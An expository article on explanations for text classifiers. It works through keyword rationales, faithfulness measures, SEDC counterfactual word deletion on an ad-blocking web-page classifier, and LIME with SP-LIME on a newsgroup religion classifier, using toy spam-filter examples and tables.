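# Keywords and Training Examples as Explanations of Text Classifiers

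## The terrorist e-mail example and what counts as an explanation

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of several classes, such as spam or not spam, or favourable or hostile reviews. Most classifiers learn from texts that people have already sorted. Many, particularly large neural networks, give no reasons for their answers. Researchers have tried to explain these answers by highlighting a few words in the classified text or by showing a few texts from the classifier's data.

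The best-known popular illustration comes from Knight's (2017) article *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*, published in *MIT Technology Review* that April. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had just picked 13 projects for a programme on explainable AI. David Gunning, the programme's manager, told Knight that machine-learning systems often produce many false alarms, so an intelligence analyst needs extra help to understand why a system recommended something. Knight wrote that some of the projects could build on a method from Carlos Guestrin's group at the University of Washington, in which a computer finds "a few examples from a data set" and presents them in a short explanation. His example was a system that classifies an e-mail as coming from a terrorist. It might draw on many millions of messages, and with the Washington method it could highlight certain keywords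 in a message.

Knight saw one drawback, in this method and in similar work at MIT that marks snippets of pathology reports. The explanations are always simplified, so "some vital information may be lost along the way". Guestrin himself thought truly interpretable AI a long way off, and described the dream as an AI that can hold a conversation and explain itself. (Language models can now hold the conversation. Whether the reasons they state are the ones that produced the answer is a separate matter.)

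The terrorist classifier is hypothetical, and Knight reported no test of one. He also did not say which information is lost or how much of it matters.

### Keywords, and three kinds of example

Knight's passage conflates two kinds of explanation. A keyword explanation is a short list of words from the input, with or without weights, that supposedly drove the decision. An example-based explanation consists of other texts. An analyst learns something about the message on the screen from seeing "package" and "Friday" highlighted, and something about the data from seeing three old e-mails. Guestrin's group offers both kinds. Their method, LIME, weights the words of a single text and has a separate step for picking a handful of texts to show. Knight's general description fits the picking of texts, but his e-mail illustration fits the weighting of words.

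"A few examples from a data set" is also ambiguous. The program might show representative examples, which are e-mails it selects because they are typical of a class or of how the classifier behaves. These give the analyst an idea of what the classifier labels as a terrorist's e-mail, but they would be the same whichever message had raised the alarm, so they cannot explain this particular alarm.

It might instead show the messages in the data that most resemble the flagged one. These do change with each flagged message, but the measure of resemblance may have nothing to do with the classifier. An ordinary search engine could find similar e-mails without running the classifier.

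Or the explanation might show influential examples, which are training texts whose removal or reweighting would noticeably change a given prediction. Because their link to the decision is causal, they may look nothing like the flagged message, or may have favored the opposite decision. They are also the hardest kind of example to find, because the direct check is to retrain the classifier without the text, which is impractical to repeat for each of several million messages.

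Knight's sentence would be true of a program that did any of these. An analyst who mistook typical e-mails for influential ones would be badly wrong about what caused the alarm.

### A filter that itemises its verdict

Some classifiers need no separate explanation method. SpamAssassin, a long-established open-source mail filter, runs many tests on each message, such as whether the sender's address has numbers mixed in with the letters. Each test that matches adds its points to a score, and tests for signs of honest mail can have negative points. The filter marks the message as spam if the score reaches a threshold, which is 5.0 by default. SpamAssassin's developers call this default "quite aggressive". They suggest 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider and advise against automatically deleting messages that score below 15.0.

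The filter also writes its result into the message. A sample header in *Spam filtering*, a guide by the vendor Egressif, shows a score of 7.3, a required score of 5.0 and the names of four tests: BAYES_99, HTML_IMAGE_ONLY_28, RDNS_NONE and DKIM_VALID. This header is already a kind of keyword explanation, and it has the typical fault of leaving out the points for each test. A reader could take all four names for signs of spam, although DKIM_VALID means that the message has a valid signature from the sending domain, which can subtract points. The longer report that the filter can attach to spam is better because it lists each test on its own line with its points and a brief description.

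That longer report is complete in a way that few explanations are, because its lines add up to the score, and the verdict depends only on the score and the threshold. Some lines, however, leave out part of what produced their points. BAYES_99 comes from a component that has learned from the words of earlier mail, and the report gives the component's points without the words. Administrators can also write rules that fire on a combination of other tests, and SpamAssassin has sub-tests that are used only in such rules and never appear in the list.

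A learned classifier can work the same way, with words in place of tests. Its training set consists of texts labeled with their correct classes. It treats each text as a bag of words: it records which words occur and ignores their order. It learns by assigning each word a number of points so that the totals separate the classes as well as possible.

### One message worked through

Suppose a filter of this kind has learned to give "click" 2.5 points, "free" 2.0, "winner" 1.5 and "invoice" −0.5. A message arrives with each of these words in it once, and no other word in it carries points. The total is 5.5 and the threshold is 5, so the message is spam, though only just. Many learned classifiers also turn the score into a probability, and this one uses

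probability of spam = 1 / (1 + exp(5 − score)).

A score exactly on the threshold gives 0.5, and a score of 5.5 gives 0.62.

The full account of this verdict consists of four weights, a threshold and a formula. A rationale is even shorter, because it is only a small part of the input text offered as the reason for the decision. The obvious candidate here is the two words with the largest weights, "click" and "free".

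How good a rationale is it? DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for rationales, define two measurements that need only the classifier and a pair of scissors. Write m(x) for the probability that the classifier gives its predicted class on the full text x, and r for the rationale. Then

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r).

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both drops in probability. Comprehensiveness should be large, because deleting the real reasons for a prediction should lower its probability. Sufficiency should be small, because the real reasons alone should be enough to support the prediction. The name "sufficiency" is misleading, since a high score means that the rationale was insufficient.

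| Words the filter sees | Score | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|
| click, free, winner, invoice | 5.5 | 0.62 |
| click, free | 4.5 | 0.38 |
| winner, invoice | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| click, free, winner | 6.0 | 0.73 |

For "click" and "free", comprehensiveness is 0.62 − 0.02 = 0.60, which is nearly as large as it could be. Sufficiency is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24, which is poor. A message with only those two words would score 4.5 and land in the inbox. A reader who takes the highlight to mean "these words made it spam" is therefore mistaken, because the message would not have been classified as spam without these words, but they were not enough on their own.

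Adding "winner" to the rationale seems to fix this, but the spam probability on the three words alone is then 0.73, higher than on the full message, and sufficiency falls to −0.11. The probability is higher because the rationale omits the one word that counted against spam. A reader who sees only the three highlighted words wouldn't know that the message also contained evidence against spam.

Real classifiers also produce such negative values. On a reading-comprehension dataset, DeYoung and colleagues had LIME rank the words of each text by importance, kept only the top-ranked ones, and averaged sufficiency over extracts of several lengths, from 1% to 50% of the text. The result was −0.079, so the classifier was on average more confident on the extracts than on the full texts. Randomly chosen words gave 0.081. Hidden counter-evidence is probably only one cause, since a classifier may also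 behave strangely on fragments unlike anything in its training set.

Hidden counter-evidence is easy to reveal, at least in a filter that adds points, by showing the weights with their signs. LIME can do this. In an illustration that MIT course slides take from LIME's inventors, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and "no fatigue" as evidence against. A plain highlight, such as the one Knight described, doesn't show whether a word counted for or against the prediction.

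Signed weights do not determine which words to show. Had the filter highlighted "click" and "winner" instead, comprehensiveness would have been 0.59, practically the same as for "click" and "free", but an analyst would have seen a different explanation. A textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University notes that any prediction has several partial explanations, which can all be correct while conveying different information. The two pairs here do differ in sufficiency (0.35 against 0.24), but only by degree, and both remain correct as partial explanations.

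A list of highlighted words, however long, also omits the threshold and the source of each word's points. An internet provider that set the threshold at 8 would deliver this message, though its words and points would be the same. "Invoice" probably got its −0.5 from genuine invoices in the training set. If retraining without them brought the weight to zero, the score would rise to 6.0. Those invoices are influential examples for this decision, although they look nothing like the message and lower the score for the class the filter chose.

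### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

It is easy to check a rationale for the toy filter against the arithmetic. Nobody can do that by eye with most classifiers, and it is tempting to accept a rationale that reads well. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore say that faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that produced the prediction, should be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

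An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. Suppose the spam message also contains the word "prize", to which the filter assigns no points. A highlight on "prize" would satisfy almost any reader, but it would be false, since deleting the word would not change the score. Suppose instead that the filter had learned to give points to "regards" because the spammers in its training set happened to sign off that way. This is a spurious cue, a word that is associated with a class in the data but has nothing to do with what the class means. A highlight on "regards" would look silly but be faithful, and it would be more useful than the highlight on "prize" to anyone deciding whether to trust the filter.

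Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects how the model made the prediction. An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. The analyst with the terrorist e-mail is in much the same position.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that explanations can help people do their work without being faithful, so helpfulness is not a test of faithfulness. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking cases and distrust the others, and their decisions would improve, yet every highlight would misrepresent what the classifier used. The example is contrived, since a program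 that knew when the classifier was wrong could just correct it, but the same logic applies to any correlation, however weak, between nice-looking explanations and right answers. Human approval measures plausibility, so a test of faithfulness has to examine the classifier itself. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are attempts at such a test, though DeYoung and colleagues call them a first version and say that the best way to measure faithfulness is an open question.

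### Why a neural classifier has no such list

The spam filter's score can be broken down word by word because each word adds the same number of points whatever other words appear with it. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption, meaning that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. They find that using highlighted words as explanations generally relies on this assumption, which they do not endorse. Even the toy filter satisfies it only when contributions are measured in points. In terms of probability, "winner" adds 0.35 when it appears with "click" and "free", but about 0.02 when it appears alone.

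The list no longer works if, in the toy example, "click" and "free" earn nothing separately but 4.5 points together, with the other weights unchanged. The message still scores 5.5, but deleting either word now lowers the score by 4.5, so the two words appear to be responsible for 9 points in total. Someone could credit each word with 2.25 points, or give all 4.5 to whichever comes first, but either choice would be a convention rather than a report of what the filter did. A rule-based filter can print the combination as a single line because a person wrote the rule and named it.

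A neural network combines its inputs in many ways that nobody wrote or named. Knight described how each simulated neuron in the first layer takes in some of the input, performs a calculation and passes a new signal to the next layer, and so on through dozens or even hundreds of layers until an output emerges. One word's contribution to that output depends on the words around it, through a very large number of intermediate quantities. All the numbers can be inspected, but none of them gives the contribution of "free" alone. Tommi Jaakkola of MIT told Knight that one might be able to understand a very small network, but not one with thousands of units in each of perhaps hundreds of layers.

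Any keyword list for such a classifier is therefore usually a post-hoc explanation, computed afterwards for a system that was not built to give one. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, say that much of the field's work consists of building simplified models that approximate the true criteria of a decision. These models are useful for teaching trained professionals what a complex system will do and how it might break. The loss that Knight worried about follows from this approximation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation which approximates a classifier's reasoning loses information by definition, and must differ from that reasoning on some inputs. Because a counter-example will eventually be found for every method, they think it is pointless to keep proving that particular methods are not perfectly faithful. They would prefer to measure how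 faithful a method is, for which classifier and on which texts.

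## Web pages blocked from advertising: the fewest words whose removal changes the decision

A highlight leaves out the threshold, so a reader cannot tell how many of the highlighted words the decision depended on. Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, proposed a keyword explanation that takes the threshold into account by listing words that would have to be removed from a text for the classifier to put it in a different class.

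The main case is a classifier that keeps advertisements off pornographic web pages. Advertisers pay for this because they don't want their brands to appear beside such material. Similar classifiers screen for hate speech, drugs and bomb-making. These systems make billions of decisions a day, too many for anyone to review, but publishers want to know why a particular page lost its advertising, and developers want to know whether the classifier was wrong.

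### Three conditions

Martens and Provost define an explanation of a document's class as a set of words that meets three conditions:

1. All the words occur in the document.
2. Removing all of them changes the class.
3. Removing only some of them does not.

In symbols, let C(D) be the class of document D, and D∖E the document without the words in E. Then C(D∖E) ≠ C(D), while C(D∖E′) = C(D) for every smaller set E′ contained in E. Removing a word means deleting every occurrence of it, which for a bag-of-words classifier simply sets the word's count to zero. (A classifier that reads words in order would receive a broken text, which is a separate difficulty.)

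The toy spam message scored 5.5 against a threshold of 5. Deleting "click" lowers the score to 3.0, deleting "free" lowers it to 3.5, and deleting "winner" lowers it to 4.0. Any one of these deletions would send the message to the inbox, so the message has three one-word explanations. The seemingly obvious rationale, "click" and "free" together, is not an explanation under this definition, because deleting either word is enough.

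The words in such an explanation need not be enough on their own. A message with only "click" in it would score 2.5.

The third condition also does not guarantee the shortest explanation. One adult page in the study had a four-word explanation ("searches", "nude", "domain" and "adult") and a six-word explanation in which "men", "lesbian" and "and" replaced "nude". Both qualify because neither contains a superfluous word.

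### How the search works

The obvious way to find the shortest explanation is to remove each word alone, then each pair, and so on, but this soon becomes impractical because a page with 100 different words has about 75 million sets of five. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, timed such a search on a classifier that predicts people's gender from the films they have watched. For one person with 34 films, the search took 117 minutes to find six films whose removal changed the prediction.

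Martens and Provost's method, SEDC (Search for Explanations for Document Classification), tries only the most promising sets:

1. Delete each word on its own and run the classifier on what is left. Any word whose deletion changes the class is an explanation.
2. Among the sets that have not changed the class, take the one that brought the score closest to changing it. Make new sets by adding each of the document's other words to it in turn.
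3. Discard any new set that contains an explanation already found, because it would break the third condition.
4. Run the classifier without the words in each remaining set, record any new explanations, and return to step 2 until there are enough explanations or the search reaches its limit.

On the toy message, the search finds all three explanations in the first step. If the threshold were 2.5, with the same words and weights, no single deletion would change the class, and each explanation would need two words. Deleting "click" would come closest, so the search would next try deleting "click" with each of the other words. It would find that deleting "click" and "free" leaves 1.0 point and deleting "click" and "winner" leaves 1.5, and it would later find the pair "free" and "winner".

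Martens and Provost prove that, for a linear classifier, no explanation is shorter than the first one SEDC finds. Each word always contributes the same number of points, so SEDC deletes words in order of their contributions, largest first. If it has to delete k words, then deleting the k − 1 words with the largest contributions was not enough, and no other k − 1 words could have taken away more points. Finding a five-word explanation for a page of 100 different words takes only 490 runs of the classifier.

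The proof fails when words interact. Suppose a filter gives 4.5 points to any message that contains "click" or "free" or both, and one point each for "winner", "prize" and "urgent". A message with all five words scores 7.5. Deleting only "click" or only "free" doesn't change the score, because the other word still earns the 4.5 points. The search therefore deletes the other three words first, which lowers the score to 4.5, enough to change the decision, and reports a three-word explanation. Deleting just "click" and "free" would have lowered the score to 3.0. The search may find this pair if it keeps running long enough.

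Martens and Provost checked how often a shorter explanation existed by trying to replace words in the explanations they had found with fewer words. Fewer than 1% of the explanations became shorter, and only by one word, though the check took up to two hours per explanation. The check was also a limited search, so it could have missed some shorter explanations.

Ramon and colleagues, who include both inventors of SEDC, later found a more serious problem, which is that SEDC fails more often on nonlinear classifiers. In tests on 13 datasets, with at most 30 words or other features in an explanation and at most 50 rounds of search, it explained an average of 98.96% of decisions by linear classifiers but 88.49% by nonlinear ones. With some nonlinear classifiers, no single deletion changed the score, so the search had to continue from a randomly chosen feature and could use up its rounds on bad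 choices. Ranking the features with LIME and deleting them from the top did somewhat better on nonlinear classifiers, explaining 91.82% of decisions. The gap between linear and nonlinear classifiers came from data about behaviour, such as Facebook likes. On the three text datasets, SEDC explained over 99% of decisions with both kinds of classifier. Those were bag-of-words classifiers, however, so the result is little evidence of how well SEDC works on neural networks that read whole sentences.

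### What the search found on adult pages

Martens and Provost obtained 25,706 web pages from a firm that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable pages. Half were adult pages according to labels from various sources, including workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The vocabulary had 73,730 words. Their linear classifier, trained on 90% of the pages, classified 96.2% of the rest correctly. It used only the pages' text, not their images or links.

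Since the classifier was linear, the firm could in principle have explained it by publishing its weights. The words with the largest weights include "welcome", "enter" and "age", which make sense because many adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age. But "porn" ranks below the top 700 words, and "xxx" below the top 10,000. Martens and Provost counted a page as explained by a list of top-weighted words if the list contained every word of at least one of the page's explanations. The list needed more than 2,000 words to explain half of the 100 pages they examined. They also trained a decision tree to imitate the classifier, but it had 327 nodes and agreed with the classifier only 87% of the time.

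Explanations of single pages were much shorter. With up to 30 words allowed, SEDC explained 84% of the pages, and the smallest explanation had 15.1 words on average. SEDC found the first explanation in about three seconds, compared with almost three minutes for a nonlinear classifier, which was slower to run. Fifteen words is still far more than the handful a reader might expect from a keyword highlight, and many of the explanations include words such as "you", "are" and "if". In a second test, on posts from 20 internet newsgroups, Martens and Provost found explanations that averaged only two or three words. In one case, the single word "atheist" explained why the classifier had put a medical post about organ donation into the category that contains the atheism newsgroup.

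The adult pages gave different results depending on whether the classifier was right:

| With at most 30 words allowed | Wrongly classified as adult | Correctly classified as adult |
|---|---|---|
| Pages explained | 90.3% | 76.0% |
| Average words in the smallest explanation | 9.2 | 15.3 |
| Average explanations found per page | 35.2 | 25.5 |

The mistakes were easier to explain, probably because many had scores only a little above the threshold, so deleting a few words was enough to change the decision. Martens and Provost find this encouraging, since mistakes are what people most want explained. The figures for mistakes probably come from a few dozen pages, because the classifier made only about a hundred errors on the test set, counting both kinds.

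The method has more trouble with pages that are obviously pornographic. A page with dozens of explicit words stays above the threshold after 30 deletions, so the search returns no explanation. One page needed about 40 deletions. Martens and Provost use the term hyper-explanation for the further information a person needs when an explanation is missing or makes no sense. Here the hyper-explanation is that the page contains so much evidence that removing a few words doesn't change the decision. They suggest showing the best partial set of words instead.

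### Which explanation to show

Deleting any one of "click", "free" or "winner" from the toy message changes the decision, so there are three equally short explanations. Ramon and colleagues break such ties by choosing the set of words whose removal lowers the score most, which here is "click". This rule is sensible, but someone shown only "click" could reasonably conclude that "free" and "winner" made no difference.

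The adult pages had dozens of explanations each, and the true numbers may be higher, because SEDC stopped searching once it had found at least ten. Martens and Provost infer that the pages contained a lot of redundant evidence. But the explanations are less varied than their number suggests. The first three for one page share six words and differ only in the seventh, which is "ac", "access" or "all".

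The choice of explanation matters more when the explanations differ in substance, as they do for the page with the four-word explanation. A publisher who sees "searches", "nude", "domain" and "adult" will probably find the decision reasonable. The six-word explanation shows that the classifier also counts "lesbian" as evidence of adult content, which could lead it to block pages that are not pornographic.

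*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a provider exploits this freedom. In its fictional example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have received a loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but not that she would also have received it as a man. The bank had said it preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so it should have given her the second explanation. The paper defines an explanation as cherry-picked if it does not rank first under the provider's own rule. Hinns and colleagues found that an outside auditor could seldom detect this, even with full access to the procedure, because the normal variation between explanations was often larger than the effect of cherry-picking. A provider can also look at all the explanations before announcing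 a rule that favours the one it prefers.

Their examples concern tables of personal data, but web pages with dozens of explanations should offer at least as much freedom to choose which one to show. However, their definition would not catch the case of "lesbian", because a provider that always shows the fewest words would show the four-word explanation and hide the six-word one without any cherry-picking. A better remedy in this case is to show several explanations that differ from each other, as *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) suggests for automated decisions in general.

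### Wrong labels and strange words

Some of the classifier's apparent mistakes seem to be errors in the labels. One page was labeled "non-adult", but its explanation contained 35 words, including "porn", "nudity", "hardcore" and "explicit". Martens and Provost conclude from these words that the page probably did contain adult content. If labels like this one are wrong, the classifier's true accuracy differs slightly from 96.2%, and some pages the table lists as wrongly classified were classified correctly.

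Other explanations pointed to real errors. Deleting "searches" and "airline" was enough to clear one page, while clearing another required deleting seven words, including "investments", "fund", "searches" and "domain". "Searches" and "domain" also appear in the explanation of the correctly classified page containing "nude". They look like spurious cues, which the classifier may have learned from pages that mostly list links to other sites.

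An explanation such as "investments" and "fund" is accurate but does not show why the classifier associates these words with pornography. In such cases, Martens and Provost propose showing a similar training page of the same class. The page most similar to the investment page shared 44 of its 57 words and was also labeled adult. It seemed to be a list of links on many topics. Its label may have been wrong, or the adult content may have been in images that the classifier could not process. The similar page can help developers investigate the problem, though it did not necessarily have much influence on the classifier.

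### Why was this page not blocked?

The same method may not be able to explain why a page was *not* classified as adult, because "non-adult" is the default class, which a page receives whenever the evidence for adult content falls short of the threshold. No particular word has to be responsible. In the toy filter, a message that contains only "invoice" scores −0.5, and no deletion can turn it into spam. The filter classifies it as non-spam because it lacks the combination of "click", "free" and "winner", and all the many other combinations that would have reached the threshold.

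Deletion is useful when a page contains adult words but other words outweigh them. For all 46 adult pages that the classifier had missed, Martens and Provost found words whose removal would have corrected the decision. The classifier would have caught one page without "policy", "gear", "found" and "blog", and another without "watch" and "bikini". Martens and Provost suggest that "bikini" may count against adult content because swimwear sites are usually harmless and the training set had too few pages that mixed bikinis with nudity.

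If the classifier was right not to block a page, the explanation is usually worthless, because it shows only that the page would look pornographic if someone deleted everything except its few suspicious words. If a missed page contains no words that the classifier treats as evidence, deleting words won't change the decision, and the useful hyper-explanation is that the vocabulary or the training set has a gap. Martens and Provost think that people who ask about a missed page usually want to know how to fix the classifier. That calls for a different tool, such as one that lets users mark the words that should have counted.

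### Rewriting the text instead of deleting words

Researchers now call these counterfactual explanations, because they describe how an input would have to change for the decision to change. In recent work on text, researchers often use a language model to rewrite the passage instead of deleting words. The model can replace "dull" with "gripping" in a review, and the result can still read like a review. Rewriting can also add words, so it can give an example of what would have changed a default decision.

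Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, which are now old. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to change its own answer, and then classified the edited text. The texts were film reviews and pairs of sentences in which the model had to judge whether one followed from the other. Larger models changed their own answers far more often (the correlation between size and success was 0.87), and each doubling in size went with a success rate about 12 percentage points higher.

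A language model can produce a convincing edit that leaves its own classification unchanged, so someone has to run the classifier again to check. SEDC cannot fail in this way, because it reports a set of words only after confirming that removing them changes the classification. For linear classifiers, there is also a proof that SEDC finds the smallest such set, but there is no similar proof for a language model's edits. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close the edits were to the original texts, and they do not claim that any edit was the smallest possible.

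Other researchers combine rewriting with keyword lists. *FitCF* (2025) gives a language model words that may have been important and asks it to change the class with minimal edits. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025), a model first picks the three most important words in a customer review, then sees a minimally edited review with a different class and may revise its choice.

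Starting from keywords can make explanations more plausible but less faithful, at least when the model picks the keywords itself. When Kalyvas and colleagues asked models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as evidence, but they changed the models' answers less often.

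## Newsgroup posts on religion: weighting words and picking posts to show

SEDC gets stuck when no single deletion changes the classifier's score, because it then has no basis for choosing which words to try next. LIME, the Washington method behind Knight's e-mail example, instead deletes many words at once, at random, thousands of times, and then estimates how much each word contributed. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tried it on a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism".

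### How LIME weights words

LIME explains the classification of one post at a time:

1. It copies the post and deletes some of the words. It picks the number of words at random, then the words themselves, and removes every occurrence of each.
2. It runs the classifier on the copy and records the probability of the class in question.
3. It gives the copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
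4. After many copies (5,000 by default), it fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities by adding up points for the words each copy still contains. The model may use at most K words.

The words and their points are the explanation. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any classifier, including one whose inner workings are secret.

In symbols, let x be the post, z a copy, f(z) the classifier's probability for that copy, and z′ a list of ones and zeros that records which words survived. LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

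L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

The loss L is the sum of g's squared errors over all the copies, with each copy z weighted by π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). Here D is a distance between texts, and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. The penalty Ω keeps the explanation short because it is zero for a model with K words or fewer and infinite for a longer one. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME first selects K words with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then recalculates their points by ordinary least squares.

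The "L" in LIME stands for "local", because g only has to imitate the classifier on texts close to the post, but this neighbourhood is large. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) shows that a copy's weight depends only on the share of distinct words it has lost. With the default settings, a copy missing half its distinct words gets about half the weight of the intact post, and a copy missing 90% of them gets about 2%. The points therefore describe how the classifier treats thousands of badly mangled copies of the post, few of which anyone would write.

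### A classifier that reads the headers

The newsgroup classifier, a nonlinear support vector machine, classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. For one of these posts, LIME's list included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion or atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues then found that "Posting", a word from the message headers, occurs in 22% of the training posts, and that 99% of those posts are in "Atheism".

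Held-out accuracy could not reveal the problem because the held-out posts come from the same newsgroups and have the same headers. *LIME*, a 2016 blog post about the method, gives figures for a similar classifier, a random forest with 92.4% accuracy. The word "Posting" appeared in almost 20% of the test posts, and only two of those were in "Christianity".

The blog post also checks an explanation by deleting words. The forest gave one newsgroup post a 0.57 probability of "Atheism", and LIME attributed 0.14 of this to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP". Removing both words should lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the classifier's new output was close to that.

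This faithful explanation is useful because it looks silly. LIME supplied only part of the diagnosis, since its list includes "Posting" but not the 22% or 99% figures. Someone had to find the word suspicious and check the training data. "Posting" is easy to suspect. However, Ribeiro and colleagues found that a classifier trained without the headers relied on the names of prolific posters, which a reader who doesn't know the newsgroup might mistake for the names of theologians.

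### Picking posts to show

Explaining one prediction reveals little about the classifier as a whole, and nobody will read thousands of explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a second method, SP-LIME (for "submodular pick"), which chooses a few posts to show with their explanations.

It starts by running LIME on every post in some collection. The results go into a matrix W with a row for each post and a column for each word, where W<sub>ij</sub> is the size of word j's weight in the explanation of post i, ignoring its sign. Each word then gets an importance,

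I<sub>j</sub> = √(Σ<sub>i</sub> W<sub>ij</sub>),

so a word that helps to explain many posts matters more than one that helps to explain a single post. The coverage of a set of posts V is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations:

c(V) = Σ<sub>j</sub> I<sub>j</sub>, over every word j with W<sub>ij</sub> > 0 for some post i in V.

Each word counts only once, even if it appears in several of the chosen posts. The task is to find the set of B posts with the highest coverage, where B is the number of posts a person is willing to read.

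Suppose there are four posts, and every word in an explanation has weight 1:

| Post | Words in its explanation | Coverage alone | Coverage added after post 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | posting, host | 3.15 | 0 |
| 2 | posting, host, re | 4.15 | – |
| 3 | posting, church | 3.15 | 1.41 |
| 4 | church, bible | 2.41 | 2.41 |

"Posting" explains three posts, so its importance is √3, or 1.73. "Host" and "church" get √2, and the other words get 1. SP-LIME picks post 2 first because it has the highest coverage. It then picks post 4, which has the lowest coverage of the four on its own but adds two new words, while post 1 would add none.

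Choosing the post that adds the most coverage at each step is a greedy method, and it may miss the best set. Finding the best set for certain is impractical for large collections. But because a post never adds more coverage to a larger set than to a smaller one it contains, the greedy choice always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible coverage. This guarantee applies only to the coverage score, so it would hold even if LIME's weights were wrong.

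SP-LIME picks posts as representative examples because their explanations together cover the words that matter to the classifier. It does not look for training posts that caused a decision. In one experiment with book and DVD reviews, it picked from a validation set that the classifier had not been trained on, so the picked reviews could not have influenced the classifier. In the example above, post 2 shows that the classifier uses "posting", but SP-LIME cannot identify which of the hundreds of training posts with that header led the classifier to use it.

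### Testing the lists on simple models and on people

Nobody knows in advance which words a neural network relies on, so Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simpler classifiers. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, and each classifier used at most ten words for any one review. On average, LIME found over 90% of these words for both kinds of classifier and both datasets. A greedy method modelled on SEDC did much worse on the decision trees, where changing one word at a time often has no effect on the prediction.

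The test checks only whether LIME lists the right words, though, not whether their weights have the right size or sign. LIME could also list ten words for each review, so it could include some wrong ones along with the right ones. The classifiers in the test were also simple enough to understand without LIME.

The experiments with people used the newsgroup posts. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier on the original posts and another on a version from which they had removed many of the words that don't generalise. As a test of real-world accuracy, they collected 819 web pages about Christianity and 819 about atheism:

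| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by the newsgroup accuracy would choose the first, which on web pages is little better than a coin toss.

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. They knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. They saw at most six posts with six words each. The explanations came from either LIME or the greedy method, and the posts were chosen either by SP-LIME's picking step or at random, with 100 workers for each of the four combinations. Workers were good at finding the better classifier in all four. They did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and with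 either method they did much better on posts picked by SP-LIME than on random ones.

In another experiment, workers improved the worse classifier by marking words it should ignore. Ten workers each saw ten posts with ten words highlighted, and retraining without the words each worker marked produced ten new classifiers. Five new workers then did the same for each of these, and five more for each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers after three rounds. Workers took 3.6 minutes per round on average. Accuracy on the web pages, which the workers never saw, rose over the rounds, and rose more with SP-LIME's posts than with random ones. Each series of three rounds removed about 200 words with SP-LIME's posts and 157 with random ones.

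These results are strong evidence that keyword lists can expose a bad classifier, but this classifier's faults were easy to spot because it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have no obvious connection to religion. Workers judge whether a word plausibly relates to religion, so they would have accepted a spurious cue that sounded religious.

### "And" and "or"

Even a perfectly computed list of weights leaves out how the words combine. Take a text with two relevant words and two classifiers. The "and" classifier returns 1 only if both words are present, and the "or" classifier returns 1 if at least one is. There are four possible copies, and an equally weighted linear fit gives these values:

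| Words left | "And" classifier | Its linear fit | "Or" classifier | Its linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| First only | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

In such a fit, a word's weight is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. This is 0.5 − 0 for the "and" classifier and 1 − 0.5 for the "or" classifier, so each word gets a weight of 0.5 in both. The two fits differ only in their constant term, which is −0.25 for "and" and +0.25 for "or", and a keyword list normally omits it. Measuring how well the line fits doesn't distinguish the two classifiers either, because every error in the table has the same size, 0.25.

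A reader who sees both words highlighted with 0.5 points each cannot tell whether a text with only one of them would get the same class. SEDC-style deletion distinguishes the two cases, because removing either word changes the decision under an "and" rule, while both must be removed under an "or" rule.

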